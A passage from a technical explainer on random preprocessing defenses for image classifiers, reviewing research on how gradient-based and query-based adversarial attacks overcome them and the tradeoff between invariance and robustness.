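# The tradeoff between invariance and robustness in stochastic preprocessing defenses

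## Random preprocessing as a defense, and the argument against it

A stochastic preprocessing defense is meant to protect a machine-learning classifier, usually one that labels images, against inputs altered to fool it. It applies a random transformation to each input before classification, such as cropping it at a random place or adding random noise. Because an attacker cannot know in advance which transformation will be applied, the hope is that altered inputs will stop working. Researchers have proposed such defenses since 2017, and others have repeatedly broken them. In *On the Limitations of Stochastic Pre-processing Defenses* (2022), Gao, Shumailov and colleagues argued that the idea itself is flawed, as well as the particular designs. They reasoned that a classifier stays accurate on ordinary images by learning to ignore the randomness, which then no longer protects it.

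### Adversarial examples and attackers

An adversarial example is an input with a small, deliberate change that makes a classifier mislabel it. *Mitigating Adversarial Effects Through Randomization* (Xie, Zhang and colleagues, 2017) shows a photograph that a neural network correctly labels a king penguin, next to a nearly identical one that the same network labels a chihuahua. The difference is so faint that the paper shows it magnified ten times.

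Here F is the classifier, x an image and y its true label. In an untargeted attack, the attacker looks for a change δ such that F(x + δ) ≠ y. In a targeted attack, which is harder, the attacker looks for a δ such that F(x + δ) = y′, where y′ is a particular wrong label. In both cases δ must be small. Its size is usually measured by the ℓ∞ norm, the largest change to any single pixel value. Gao and colleagues set the limit, or budget, at ε = 8/255. Image files store each color value as a whole number from 0 to 255, so the attacker may change every value in the image, but none by more than 8 steps, about 3% of the range.

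The budget is a proxy for "a person would not notice", as Sitawarin, Golan-Strieb and Wagner (2022) explain in *Demystifying the Adversarial Robustness of Random Transformation Defenses*. It also varies between papers. Sitawarin and colleagues allow 16/255 on large photographs and 8/255 on small ones, and some earlier work measures the Euclidean length of δ instead, so percentages from different papers are rarely directly comparable.

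The attacker searches within the budget for the δ that maximizes the loss L(x + δ, y), the same quantity that training minimizes, usually using projected gradient descent (PGD), which takes many small steps along the gradient.

How well a defense works depends heavily on what the attacker knows. A white-box attacker knows the network's weights, the transformations and the distribution from which the defense samples them, but not which ones it will sample at test time. A query-only attacker can only submit images and see the network's outputs. Gao and colleagues' argument concerns the white-box attacker. They concede that random transformations hinder a query-only attacker with few queries, because the randomness adds noise to the search. But this attacker may still identify the transformations and simulate them locally, unless the defender keeps changing them.

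Some early evidence for random preprocessing came from tests against attackers weaker than their labels suggest. *Countering Adversarial Images using Input Transformations* (Guo, Rana and colleagues, 2017) criticizes other defenses for violating Kerckhoffs's principle from cryptography, because an attacker who knows about them can change the attack. Yet the paper's own "gray-box" attacker has the network's weights and does not know that a defense exists.

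### One image through the defense

Write t_θ for the transformation, where θ stands for all the random choices that go into it. The defended classifier is then

F_θ(x) = F(t_θ(x)),

and labelling one image takes four steps: draw θ, transform the image, classify the result, and (in most designs) repeat and vote.

The random draw θ can be simple. In the Gaussian-noise defense, θ is one random number for each color value of the image, with mean zero and a standard deviation σ that the defender chooses. At σ = 0.25, on a scale where pixel values run from 0 to 1, the noise typically changes a value by about 64 steps out of 255, eight times the attacker's budget. Randomized smoothing uses the same noise to prove guarantees about single predictions. In the defense of Xie and colleagues, θ is a size and a position. The defense resizes a 299-pixel image to a random whole-number side length from 299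 to 330 pixels, then places it at random inside a 331-pixel frame, which gives 12,528 possible versions of each image.

*Barrage of Random Transforms for Adversarially Robust Defense* (Raff, Sylvester and colleagues, 2019) introduced BaRT, a defense based on the idea that many weak defenses might add up to a strong one. BaRT has a pool of 25 image transformations, including noise injection and a reduction in the number of colors. For each image, it randomly picks up to ten and applies them in a random order. Sitawarin and colleagues formalize this as three random choices for each place in the sequence: which type of transformation to use, whether to apply it, and how strongly.

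Xie's defense resizes the penguin slightly and fills the rest of the frame with zeros, so the bird is still easy for a network to detect. Guo and colleagues' cropping defense alters the image more. It cuts a 90×90 square out of a 224×224 image, about a sixth of its area, and enlarges the square to full size, so one crop may show the bird's head and the next mostly ice. BaRT applies each of its chosen transformations to the output of the last.

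The classifier then labels the transformed image as usual. Xie and colleagues can leave their networks unchanged because the resizing stays within a narrow range; they report that a wider range would greatly reduce accuracy on ordinary images. Stronger transformations require a classifier trained on such images. Guo and colleagues use a network trained on cropped and rescaled images, and the BaRT team fine-tuned theirs on transformed ones. Even so, cropping reduced accuracy on unmodified photographs from ImageNet, a standard collection with 1,000 classes, from about 76% for the undefended network to 65.41%. NVIDIA's *Combating Adversarial Attacks with a Barrage of Random Transforms (BaRT)*, a post on the same work as the BaRT paper, reports nearly the same drop for BaRT, from 76% to 65%.

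A single draw makes the answer a matter of luck, so most designs take several. In a majority vote the defense draws θ₁, …, θₙ independently and returns the most frequent label:

ŷ(x) = the class c for which the number of draws with F(t_θᵢ(x)) = c is largest.

Suppose that over 500 draws, the number Gao and colleagues use, the network predicts "king penguin" 300 times, "chihuahua" 120 times and something else 80 times. The defense returns "king penguin", and would very probably do so again on another 500 draws. Other designs average the network's scores instead of counting its predictions. Guo and colleagues average over 30 crops, and Xie and colleagues averaged over 30 random versions in a 2017 competition, where they came second of 107 teams. Sitawarin and colleagues found that averaging scores worked better than counting predictions.

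*Stochastic Security* (2020) points out that the average of the classifier's output over all possible draws is a deterministic function of x. The more draws the defense averages over, the closer it comes to being a fixed classifier.

### What the designers claimed

The designers of these defenses gave much the same reason for expecting randomness to help. Xie and colleagues argued that "the attacker does not know the specific transformation". Guo and colleagues reasoned that an attacker would need a perturbation that works on "the entire distribution of images" the defense might produce, which is harder than fooling a network on one image. The NVIDIA post describes the attacker's task as finding "a single perturbation that could survive all of the possible transformations".

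Both defenses looked effective. The cropping defense labelled between 41% and 50% of images correctly under four kinds of attack. BaRT with ten transformations per image labelled 36% correctly under an attack that reduced the undefended network's accuracy to 0%. According to the post, running all the attacks took almost a year of computing time on an NVIDIA DGX machine.

But an attacker doesn't have to do as much as this reasoning assumes. Under a majority vote, an altered image only has to fool the network on enough draws to swing the vote. The attacker also doesn't have to consider every version of the image. Xie and colleagues thought an attack on all 12,528 versions was computationally impossible and tested an attacker who optimized against 21 of them. Using a strong iterative attack, that attacker reduced the accuracy of one defended network, Inception-v3, to 62.9%, compared with 96.9%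 against an attacker who didn't know about the defense. *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security* (2018) reports a direct way around the cropping defense called expectation over transformation (EOT), which averages the attack's gradient over several random draws at each step. Gao and colleagues reported that 30 draws per step gave a 100% success rate against both Guo's and Xie's defenses.

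BaRT went unbroken for three years. Sitawarin and colleagues then rebuilt it on a ten-class subset of ImageNet, where it labelled 88% of unmodified images correctly. The kind of attack BaRT's designers had used reduced accuracy to 52%, and a stronger attack reduced it to 25%.

*On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses* (2020) concludes that defenses without a principled use of randomness "rarely benefit from its addition". This is a generalization from broken defenses, and it doesn't explain why they break. Gao and colleagues try to explain why, but the meaning of their argument depends on how one measures robustness.

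### Measuring accuracy and robustness

Clean accuracy is the share of unmodified images that the classifier labels correctly. Accuracy under attack is the share of all images that it still labels correctly after the attacker has altered them. Conditional robust accuracy looks only at the images that the classifier got right before the attack, and gives the share of those that it still gets right afterwards:

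Pr[F_θ(x + δ) = y | F_θ(x) = y].

Gao and colleagues call this last quantity simply "robust accuracy", a name that many other papers use for accuracy under attack.

A hypothetical defended classifier labels 40 of 100 images correctly, and 36 of those 40 are still correct after an attack. Its accuracy under attack is 36%, and its conditional robust accuracy is 36 out of 40, or 90%. A hypothetical undefended classifier labels 80 of the images correctly before the attack and 48 after it, so its accuracy under attack is 48% and its conditional robust accuracy is 60%.

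| Measure | Defended | Undefended |
|---|---|---|
| Clean accuracy | 40% | 80% |
| Accuracy under attack | 36% | 48% |
| Conditional robust accuracy | 90% | 60% |
| Attack success rate (untargeted) | 10% | 40% |

The undefended classifier is the better choice because it gives more correct answers with or without an attacker, even though the defended one is far more robust by the conditional measure. The defended classifier scores 90% partly because the measure leaves out the difficult images that the classifier had already misclassified before any attack.

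The attack success rate in the last row is the share of images that meet the attacker's goal after the attack, among those that did not meet it before. For an untargeted attack, it is one minus the conditional robust accuracy, so it also leaves out images the classifier got wrong before the attack. For a targeted attack, it covers every image that the classifier did not already give the target label, including some it had misclassified.

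Published figures mix these measures. BaRT's 36% is its accuracy under attack, and its clean accuracy is 65%. If the attack turned no wrong answers into right ones, about 55% of the images BaRT classified correctly without an attack remained correct under attack. Xie and colleagues tested only on images that all four of their networks labelled correctly without the defense. Their Inception-v3 network therefore starts at 100%, although NVIDIA lists it at 78% on ImageNet, and its 97.3% accuracy with randomization and no attack also applies only to these easier images. Guo and colleagues define an attack's success as the share of all predictions it changes, including those that were already wrong.

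Accuracy also differs from invariance, the property of giving the same label whatever the draw. In the strict form that Gao and colleagues use, F is invariant to the defense if

F(t_θ(x)) = F(x) for every θ and every x.

Real classifiers only approach perfect invariance. Their rate of invariance, Pr[F_θ(x) = F(x)], is the probability that the defended classifier agrees with the undefended one. Neither definition depends on the true label, so a classifier that classifies the penguin as a chihuahua both without any transformation and on every random draw is perfectly invariant on that image.

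### The dilemma

The argument against random preprocessing starts from the claim that a little randomness does not stop an attack, because an attacker who takes many small steps meets a new random draw at each step and so averages over the draws. The defender therefore adds more randomness, but the classifier then mislabels ordinary images because their transformed versions differ from the images it was trained on. To recover the lost accuracy, the defender trains the classifier on transformed images and takes a vote over many draws. Both remedies make the answer depend less on the draw, which means they raise invariance. A fully invariant classifier gives every image the label it would have given without the defense, so an altered image that fools the undefended classifier also fools the defended one.

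The last of these claims follows logically from the strict definition. The earlier ones are empirical, and how much protection is lost as invariance rises has to be measured. *Can stochastic pre-processing defenses protect your models?*, a plain-language companion piece by Gao, Shumailov and colleagues, describes training on transformed images as "teaching the model to ignore pre-processing altogether". It also attributes any robustness these defenses show to the errors they introduce. Errors can have this effect because the conditional measure can rise when a classifier fails on the images nearest to being misclassified.

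The weakest point in the argument is its requirement that invariance hold for "every x". Strict invariance covers altered images as well as ordinary ones, but a defender needs it only on ordinary images to keep clean accuracy high. A classifier that was invariant to the randomness on ordinary images but not on altered ones would avoid the tradeoff, and Gao and colleagues name this as a goal for future defenses. In their experiment, fine-tuning a classifier on images from a reduced BaRT with at most six transformations did not produce such a classifier. Clean accuracy rose above 90%, but the attack's success rate also rose to nearly 100%.

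## How attackers cope with the randomness

Projected gradient descent (PGD), the usual white-box attack, needs only a small change to handle random preprocessing, and against many published defenses it needs none. Attackers who can only submit images and see the model's outputs have more trouble, and the more favorable results for random noise defenses come from tests against these attackers.

### The gradient of a random defense

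Write f_θ(x) for the scores that the network gives to the transformed image t_θ(x). PGD starts from the original image x₀ and repeats the update

xᵢ₊₁ = clip( xᵢ + α · sgn ∇L(f_θ(xᵢ), y) ).

For each pixel value, the gradient ∇L shows whether raising or lowering it would increase the loss. The function sgn keeps only the gradient's sign, α is the step size, and clip moves any value more than ε from x₀ back to that limit. In a targeted attack, the attacker subtracts the step instead of adding it and replaces y with the target label y′. PGD-k means k such steps.

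Against a random defense, θ is a new draw at every step, so each gradient is exact for one version of the image and only roughly right for the others. Expectation over transformation (EOT) replaces the single gradient with the mean of m gradients from independent draws θ₁, …, θₘ:

xᵢ₊₁ = clip( xᵢ + α · sgn [ (1/m) Σⱼ ∇L(f_θⱼ(xᵢ), y) ] ).

As m grows, the mean approaches the gradient of the expected loss over all draws, and its random error shrinks in proportion to 1/√m. EOT is usually justified as giving the "correct gradients" of a randomized model, and Gao and colleagues asked whether an attacker needs them.

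EOT-m computes m gradients per step, one for each random draw, so comparing attacks by their number of steps is misleading. PGD-100 with one draw per step takes a hundred times as many steps as PGD-1 with 100 draws, but both compute 100 gradients. Gao and colleagues therefore measure an attack's strength by its total number of gradient computations, k × m for k steps. This is also roughly its running time when the images under attack already fill the graphics card's memory, because the draws then have to run one after another. An attacker with enough spare memory to hold m copies of every image can run the draws in parallel and waits for only k rounds, so k × m overstates the time EOT takes.

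A white-box attacker has good reason to make both k and m large, as Gao and colleagues acknowledge. The product k × m is useful for comparing attacks fairly, but it limits attackers in practice only when each gradient takes a lot of computation, as in attacks on defenses that clean images with a diffusion model.

### Why small steps already average

PGD without EOT uses a new random draw at each step, and the effects of the steps accumulate. If 60% of the draws give a positive gradient for one pixel value and 40% a negative one, and this stays true as the image changes, each step raises the value by α with probability 0.6 and lowers it by α with probability 0.4. The value therefore moves in the right direction by an average of 0.2α per step.

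With α = 1/255, forty steps produce an average drift of 8/255, which is the whole budget. But the standard deviation is about 6/255, so a fair number of pixels end up moving in the wrong direction. With α = 0.1/255 and four hundred steps, the average drift is the same and the standard deviation falls to about 2/255. These figures ignore clipping at the budget limit. The drift grows in proportion to the number of steps, while the standard deviation grows only with the square root of that number, so taking many small steps has much the same effect as averaging many gradients before one large step.

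PGD with small steps follows the most common gradient sign across the random draws, while EOT follows the sign of the mean gradient. For example, if 60% of the draws give a slightly positive gradient and 40% a strongly negative one, plain PGD raises the pixel and EOT lowers it.

Gao and colleagues describe the effect as an implicit expectation across iterations, and their experiments on step size fit this account. On a network defended by Gaussian noise, plain PGD did best with small steps, whereas EOT needed larger ones. They conjecture that a single noisy gradient justifies only a small step. In another test, the network's accuracy was nearly the same under plain PGD with small steps as under EOT with large steps when both had computed the same number of gradients. The attack optimizer that Sitawarin and colleagues used against BaRT also pools information across steps, because it carries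 momentum from one step to the next.

### Defenses broken with EOT switched off

Gao and colleagues first tested a defense that rotates each image by a random angle between −90 and 90 degrees. They attacked 1,000 ImageNet photographs, using 50 gradients per image. PGD-10 with EOT-5 and PGD-50 without EOT both succeeded on 100% of the images in the untargeted attack and on 99.0% in the targeted one. Averaging gradients over several random rotations before each step therefore did not improve the attack, even with this wide range of angles.

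They then took five published defenses that earlier papers had broken with EOT. Using those papers' own code, they set the number of draws per step to one and otherwise changed only settings such as the number of steps and the step size.

| Defense | Where the randomness is | Gradients with EOT | Success | Gradients without EOT | Success |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random cropping | input image | 30,000 | 100% | 1,000 | 99.0% |
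| Random resizing and padding | input image | 30,000 | 100% | 200 | 100% |
| Activation pruning | inside the network | 5,000 | 100% | 500 | 100% |
| Discontinuous activation | none | 100,000 | 100% | 40,000 | 98.4% |
| Statistical detection | noise used in a test for attacks | 4,000 | 100% | 4,000 | 96.1% |

The cropping defense labelled each image by a vote over 30 random crops. The attacker computed the gradient of only one crop at each step, with a step size a hundred times smaller than in the original attack. This attack succeeded on all but 1% of the images.

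The attack on resizing is the most efficient, using 200 gradients where the earlier attack used 30,000. Averaging across steps may not be the reason. The attack kept the original step size of 0.1, and its budget was 8/255, or about 0.03. If both numbers are on the same 0-to-1 scale, each step moves every pixel with a nonzero gradient to one edge of its allowed range and erases what the previous steps did. A better explanation would then be that resizing adds so little randomness that a change computed for one version of an image works on nearly all the others, with no averaging needed.

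The other three rows are less relevant to random preprocessing. Activation pruning randomly sets some of the network's internal values to zero and doesn't change the image. Discontinuous activation keeps the largest values in a layer and discards the rest, so the same image always gets the same answer. The randomness was in the attack, which averaged gradients at up to 20,000 random points near the image because the network's jumps made the gradient at any single point unhelpful. Gao and colleagues included this defense because the published attack had relied heavily on EOT. Statistical detection flags attacks instead of trying to label them correctly. It adds noise to an image and treats the image as an attack if the network's answer is suspiciously stable. Gao and colleagues didn't tune the step size for this defense, which may account for some of the 3.9 points lost.

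Gao and colleagues conclude that most stochastic defenses have too little randomness to stop even standard attacks. Their evidence is convincing for the defenses they tested, but the sample is small. Only cropping, resizing and the rotation example randomize the input before classification, and all five published defenses were already known to be broken.

BaRT's noise component picks the type and strength of the noise at random. Against it, PGD-10 with EOT-10 and PGD-100 without EOT both reached nearly 100% success in targeted attacks, using 100 gradients each.

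### Where EOT does help

EOT starts to matter when the noise is strong. Gao and colleagues attacked ImageNet networks that other researchers had trained on images with added Gaussian noise. At σ = 0.25, plain PGD did well if it ran for enough steps. At σ = 0.5, PGD with EOT did better than plain PGD whenever both used the same number of gradients. With 1,000 gradients, PGD-100 with EOT-10 succeeded in 40.3% of targeted attacks, compared with 34.8% for PGD-1,000 without EOT.

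At σ = 0.5 the network labels 57% of unmodified images correctly, compared with about 76% for an ordinary network of the same design. The defense had enough randomness to make plain PGD inefficient, but it lowered clean accuracy by about 19 points, and the gain from EOT was 5.5 points.

The comparison shows that EOT is one way to use the available gradient computations, and that it helps when gradients differ greatly between random draws. Gao and colleagues add that targeted attacks are more likely to benefit, because their goal is stricter and needs more precise gradients. The comparison does not show that evaluators can drop EOT, and Gao and colleagues state that their results do not invalidate it for stronger tests. The remaining 60% of images may not be safe, because the success rate at 1,000 gradients is a lower bound on what an attacker could achieve with more.

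If an evaluator reports only that EOT broke a defense, readers may assume that the defense would stop a simpler attack. Gao and colleagues recommend tuning the standard attack first, to find the weakest attack that succeeds.

They did not use EOT in their own tests of the tradeoff between invariance and robustness. Instead, they ran 200 steps of an automatic version of PGD with one draw per step, on noise of up to σ = 0.5, a level at which they had found EOT useful. They argue that applying the same attack before and after fine-tuning is enough for a comparison. This is reasonable for showing the direction of the change, but the size is less certain, because some of the protection measured before fine-tuning could be due to the weakness of the attack. In a smaller experiment on CIFAR-10, a collection of tiny photographs in ten classes, they used 20 draws per step and found a change in the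 same direction.

Sharad, Truong and colleagues (2020), in *On the Security of Randomized Defenses Against Adversarial Samples*, see more value in randomness. They tested three defenses, including random cropping, against white-box attackers who used EOT and approximated gradients through steps with no usable derivative. The attackers defeated all three, but as the defender increased the randomness, the attacks needed more iterations or larger changes to the image. Sharad and colleagues suggest that randomized classifiers may therefore be safe enough where an attacker has to work in real time or can barely alter the image. Their finding is compatible with Gao and colleagues' results, because an attack slowed by randomness can still take very little computation, as one that needs 200 gradients does.

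### When the attacker can only ask questions

A query-only attacker has to estimate gradients from the network's outputs, which may be a score for every class or only the predicted label. Most work on noise defenses concerns attackers who see scores, because score-based attacks need far fewer queries.

Let s(x) be the score of the true class minus the highest score of any other class. The network mislabels the image once s(x) falls below zero. To find out how to lower it, the attacker picks a random direction u, with every entry drawn from a standard normal distribution, submits both x and x + μu for some small probe size μ, and computes

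g = [ s(x + μu) − s(x) ] / μ · u.

g points along u if the score rises in that direction, and the opposite way if it falls. The average of g over many random directions approximates the gradient of s (strictly, of a slightly blurred version of s), and the attacker moves the image against this gradient.

Qin, Fan and colleagues (2021), in *Random Noise Defense Against Query-Based Black-Box Attacks*, studied what happens when the defender adds fresh Gaussian noise of standard deviation σ to every query. The two answers now come from two differently disturbed images. If v₁ and v₂ are the two noise patterns and the network's scores are roughly linear over such small distances, the difference the attacker measures is

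s(x + μu + σv₁) − s(x + σv₂) ≈ μ ∇s·u + σ ∇s·(v₁ − v₂).

The attacker wants to know the term μ ∇s·u, which has a typical size of μ‖∇s‖, where ‖∇s‖ is the length of the gradient. The other term is noise with a typical size of √2 σ‖∇s‖, so the ratio of noise to signal is √2 σ/μ. With σ = 0.02 and μ = 0.001, values that Qin and colleagues used together, the noise is about 28 times as large as the signal.

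An attacker can still recover the gradient by trying more directions, because the noise averages out. To first order, reaching the same precision takes 1 + 2(σ/μ)² times as many queries. That is three times as many when the noise σ and the probe μ are the same size, and about 800 times as many when the noise is 20 times larger. Qin and colleagues prove a similar result, in which the number of queries grows with (σ/μ + √2/2)². Their theorem gives only an upper bound on the number of queries, so it doesn't prove that every attacker needs more as the noise grows, although the first-order calculation suggests this.

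Because the attacker chooses μ, they can raise it to lower the ratio σ/μ and weaken the defense. When Qin and colleagues set both σ and μ to 0.01 on CIFAR-10, a common gradient-estimating attack called NES almost never failed. They criticize earlier studies for overlooking this and so overestimating the protection from small noise. One of those studies, *On the Effectiveness of Small Input Noise* (Byun, Go and Kim, 2021), tested eight attacks and reported that small noise neutralizes most query-based attacks with almost no loss of accuracy. But raising μ too far weakens the attack, because it then measures the slope over too long a distance. On ImageNet, raising μ from 0.01 to 0.05 increased the failure rate of NES from 5.1% to 22.8%.

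Search-based attacks do not use gradients. The best-known one, the Square attack, changes a randomly placed square of the image and keeps the change if s falls. Noise can therefore harm the attacker only by reversing this comparison, which makes the attack reject a good change or keep a bad one. Qin and colleagues bound the probability of such a reversal, and the bound shrinks as the change in score grows.

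The length of the gradient, ‖∇s‖, appears in both terms of the equation and cancels out of the ratio. Fine-tuning a network on noisy images therefore makes it less sensitive to the defender's noise and to the attacker's probe in the same proportion. To the extent that the linear approximation holds, training the network to ignore the noise does not help an attacker who sees only noisy answers. Qin and colleagues use fine-tuning to allow stronger noise with less loss of accuracy. On ImageNet, increasing the noise from σ = 0.02 to σ = 0.05 with a fine-tuned network raised the failure rate of NES from 24.5% to 42.1%, while clean accuracy fell from 73.00% to 71.15%. Fine-tuning without noise at test time gave a failure rate of only 3%, so most of the protection came from the noise. This is less clear on CIFAR-10, where NES already failed 40.7% of the time against the fine-tuned network with no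 noise added.

### How far averaging the answers undoes the noise

An attacker who suspects noise can apply the idea behind EOT to queries by submitting each probe M times and averaging the answers. This reduces the noise by a factor of √M. In the example with σ = 0.02 and μ = 0.001, the attacker would need about 800 pairs of queries for a single direction just to make the noise as small as the signal. A different tactic is to resubmit one finished image until the classifier mislabels it by chance, though its success depends on how the defense votes.

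Qin and colleagues tested M = 1, 5 and 10 with these values of σ and μ for NES. When they let the query limit grow with M, from 10,000 to 100,000, the failure rate of NES on CIFAR-10 fell from 48.4% to 34.2%, while the average number of queries in a successful attack rose from 1,448 to 5,763. On ImageNet the failure rate fell only from 76.2% to 69.1%. With the limit held at 10,000 queries, averaging made NES slightly worse on ImageNet because it left the attack fewer steps. Averaging helped the Square attack more, which they tested with a much larger μ of 0.1. Still with a limit of 10,000 queries, averaging ten answers reduced its failure rate from 30.1% to 12.1% on CIFAR-10 and from 35.3% to 17.1% on ImageNet.

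These tests held μ fixed, and the value used for NES favored the defender. When Qin and colleagues tuned both μ and M for each attack, NES failed on only 5% of CIFAR-10 images at the same noise level. The two experiments may have used different networks, but the gap is wide enough to suggest that choosing a better probe size helps this attacker more than repeating each query ten times.

With unlimited averaging, the two answers converge to the network's mean score under the noise at x + μu and at x, so their difference contains no noise. The attacker still sees the mean score instead of the undefended network's score, but the two functions are nearly the same if the network is nearly invariant to the noise. Qin and colleagues also argue that averaging has a limited effect in principle, since their bound keeps a term that depends on σ even when M is infinite, but that term comes from the way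 they derive the bound.

*ADS-C* (2026), a paper on protecting classifiers from being copied through their answers, concludes that repetition can undo any defense that randomizes each query, and makes its own distortion a fixed function of the input. But repeating a query recovers the mean answer, which equals the clean answer only if the noise averages to zero.

### Measured costs, and whether the attacker adapted

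Three papers give comparable figures for the Square attack, all allowing it to change each pixel value by at most 0.05 on a 0-to-1 scale. *Random Logit Scaling* (Dashtbani, Dousti Gandomani and Sadeghzadeh, 2026) compared adding noise to the input, to the network's internal features and to its output scores, with up to 10,000 queries per image. *Mitigating Black-Box Score-Based Query Attacks via Gradient Confusion* (Javeri, Hezareh and colleagues, 2026) allowed only 1,000 queries per image. Each result in the table gives the attack's success rate and the average number of queries in successful attacks.

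| Defense | Tested by | Images | Clean accuracy lost (points) | Without defense | With defense | Attacker adapted? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Input noise, σ = 0.02 | Qin and colleagues | CIFAR-10 | 3.0 | 98%, 137 | 88%, 762 | Yes |
| Input noise, σ = 0.02 | Qin and colleagues | ImageNet | 1.9 | 100%, 77 | 90%, 82 | Yes |
| Input noise, σ = 0.05, fine-tuned network | Qin and colleagues | CIFAR-10 | 4.2 | 98%, 137 | 62%, 1,207 | Yes |
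| Input noise, σ = 0.05, fine-tuned network | Qin and colleagues | ImageNet | 3.8 | 100%, 77 | 85%, 1,010 | Yes |
| Input noise, σ = 0.02 | Dashtbani and colleagues | CIFAR-10 | 3.4 | 100%, 115 | 79%, 538 | No |
| Input noise, σ = 0.02 | Dashtbani and colleagues | ImageNet | 2.1 | 100%, 74 | 75%, 179 | No |
| Feature noise | Dashtbani and colleagues | CIFAR-10 | 0.6 | 100%, 115 | 71%, 668 | No |
| Feature noise | Dashtbani and colleagues | ImageNet | 0.2 | 100%, 74 | 78%, 509 | No |
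| Score noise | Dashtbani and colleagues | CIFAR-10 | 0.4 | 100%, 115 | 66%, 500 | No |
| Score noise | Dashtbani and colleagues | ImageNet | 2.2 | 100%, 74 | 88%, 217 | No |
| Input noise, σ = 0.01 | Javeri and colleagues | CIFAR-10 | 1.0 | 99%, 112 | 81%, 179 | No |
| Input noise, σ = 0.01 | Javeri and colleagues | ImageNet | 0.2 | 99%, 134 | 83%, 126 | No |

The query counts cover only attacks that succeeded, so a defense that stops all the slow attacks and lets the quick ones through can make attacks appear to need fewer queries. This is why Javeri and colleagues' average query count on ImageNet goes down when they add noise.

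Small input noise does little against the Square attack on ImageNet. A tuned attack still succeeded on 90% of the images, after 82 queries on average instead of 77. The same noise tripled the number of queries NES needed, from 1,032 to 3,042, and made it fail on about a quarter of the images. But attackers can choose their attack, so the result for the best one matters most. By that measure, only the stronger noise with a fine-tuned network greatly increased the number of queries on ImageNet, although on CIFAR-10 the weaker noise had already raised the average from 137 to 762. The stronger noise lowered clean accuracy by about four points, and the attacker still succeeded on 62% of CIFAR-10 images and 85% of ImageNet images.

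Dashtbani and colleagues also ran an adapted attack on CIFAR-10, averaging up to ten answers per probe. Against input noise of σ = 0.02, the Square attack's success rose from 57% with no averaging to 74% with ten answers. Because they fixed the number of steps at 1,000, averaging ten answers also gave the attacker ten times as many queries. In their main experiment, the same attack used 10,000 queries without averaging and succeeded 79% of the time, on a different sample of images. The extra queries therefore seem to have helped at least as much when the attacker used them for new steps. The same pattern appears for white-box attackers and weakly random defenses, but it conflicts with Qin and colleagues' finding that averaging helps the Square attack at a fixed query limit. The two papers use different attack settings, and the question is open.

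In *Adversarial Robustness of Deep Learning-Based Thyroid Nodule Segmentation in Ultrasound*, Dietrich and McShannon (2026) tested a defense that averages five randomly rescaled and blurred copies of each scan. They scored the overlap between the network's outline of a nodule and a radiologist's outline from 0 to 1. An attack with 500 queries reduced the score from 0.76 to 0.47, and the random defense raised it to 0.55 while lowering the score on unmodified scans by 0.003. They did not adapt the attack to the defense, but prepared the altered images against the undefended network and then passed them through the defense. A fixed blur and filter with no randomness raised the score slightly more, to 0.57, so this experiment is no evidence that the randomness helped. Neither defense helped significantly against an attack that altered the image's frequency components.

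Dashtbani and colleagues propose random logit scaling, which multiplies all the class scores, before their conversion to probabilities, by one random positive number m for each query. This misleads an attacker who compares scores across queries, but it never changes which class scores highest, so the label is invariant to the randomness and clean accuracy is unchanged. With m drawn between 0.5 and 1,000, the Square attack's success rate on CIFAR-10 fell from 100% to 43%. When the attacker adapted by averaging ten answers per probe, in a test that allowed 1,000 steps, the success rate rose from 36% to 43%. Invariance and protection can therefore coexist when the protection consists of hiding information from an attacker who needs scores. Random logit scaling gives no protection against an attacker who has the network's weights, and Dashtbani and colleagues say that it has limited effect on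 one who reads only labels.

This defense may also be easier to get around than the averaging test suggests, because an attacker could cancel the randomness instead of averaging over it. The threat model lets the attacker see the scaled scores. Multiplying every score by m doesn't change the ratio of two score differences, so an attacker who searched on such a ratio instead of the raw gap would see no randomness.

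Javeri and colleagues avoid randomness because an attacker can average it away. Their gradient confusion defense slightly alters the probabilities it returns so that the attacker's estimate of the gradient points in a misleading direction. The alteration is always the same for the same image, so repeated queries do not reveal the original probabilities. On ImageNet, with a transformer network, the plain Square attack succeeded against this defense 33.8% of the time. They also tried two adapted versions of the attack. One averages ten answers and succeeded 24.0% of the time, and the other reverses direction whenever progress stalls and succeeded 30.1% of the time. Both did worse than the plain attack, so these tests are weak evidence of what an attacker who really adapted to this defense could do.

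## The argument worked through in one dimension

A classifier that completely ignores a defense's randomness gets no protection from it. Gao and colleagues give a further argument for classifiers that only partly ignore the randomness, using a model whose input is a single number and which is small enough to check by hand. Their result holds in that model, but its meaning depends on how robustness is measured.

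### When the classifier ignores the randomness completely

Strict invariance means that F(t_θ(x)) = F(x) for every θ and every x. For example, suppose a defense flips each photograph left to right with probability one half, and the network adds its scores for the photograph and its mirror image before picking a label. A flip only swaps the two terms of that sum, so the network is strictly invariant and the flip never changes its label, whether that label is right or wrong.

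An attacker who has the network's weights can therefore switch the defense off on their own copy and attack F directly. Clean accuracy, accuracy under attack and conditional robust accuracy are the same with or without the defense.

Gao and colleagues add that the gradients are the same too. That requires the network's scores to be invariant, not only its labels. The attacker doesn't need the gradients to match, though, because the undefended copy supplies usable ones. Kamath, Deshpande and colleagues (2021), in *Can we have it all?*, had already observed something similar about rotations and shifts. If a classifier is strictly invariant to a rotation, an attacker can change the same share of its predictions on rotated images as on the originals.

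Partial invariance gives a weaker guarantee. Let x′ be an altered image that an attacker prepared against the undefended classifier. The defended classifier can label x′ correctly only if the undefended one does so too, or if the two disagree about x′. So

accuracy on x′ with the defense ≤ accuracy on x′ without it + Pr[F_θ(x′) ≠ F(x′)].

If the attack leaves the undefended network with 2% accuracy, and the two classifiers agree on 90% of the altered images, the defense can raise accuracy on those images to at most 12%. This limit depends on agreement on the altered images. Gao and colleagues compute the rate of invariance on ordinary inputs, and high agreement there doesn't by itself limit the defense's accuracy under attack.

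### A classifier that sees one number

In the model, each input x is a single number, and the two classes, y = −1 and y = +1, are equally common. Within each class, x follows a normal distribution centered on the label with a standard deviation of 1, written x|y ~ N(y, 1). The best possible classifier is F(x) = sgn(x), which outputs +1 for positive inputs and −1 for negative ones. An attacker may move x by up to ε in either direction.

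The defense replaces x with x + θ, where θ ~ N(1, σ²). It therefore moves every input to the right by 1 on average and also blurs it. Gao and colleagues chose this form because common preprocessing defenses both add randomness and push inputs away from the data on which the classifier trained. The defended classifier is

F_θ(x) = sgn(x + θ − k),

where k is the decision boundary, the only thing that training can change.

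For class +1, x + θ has mean 2 and variance 1 + σ². Write s for √(1 + σ²), and Φ(z) for the probability that a standard normal number falls below z. The classifier is right when x + θ lies above k, which has probability Φ((2 − k)/s). For class −1, x + θ has mean 0, and the classifier is right when it lies below k, with probability Φ(k/s). Averaging over the two classes gives

clean accuracy C = ½ [ Φ(k/s) + Φ((2 − k)/s) ].

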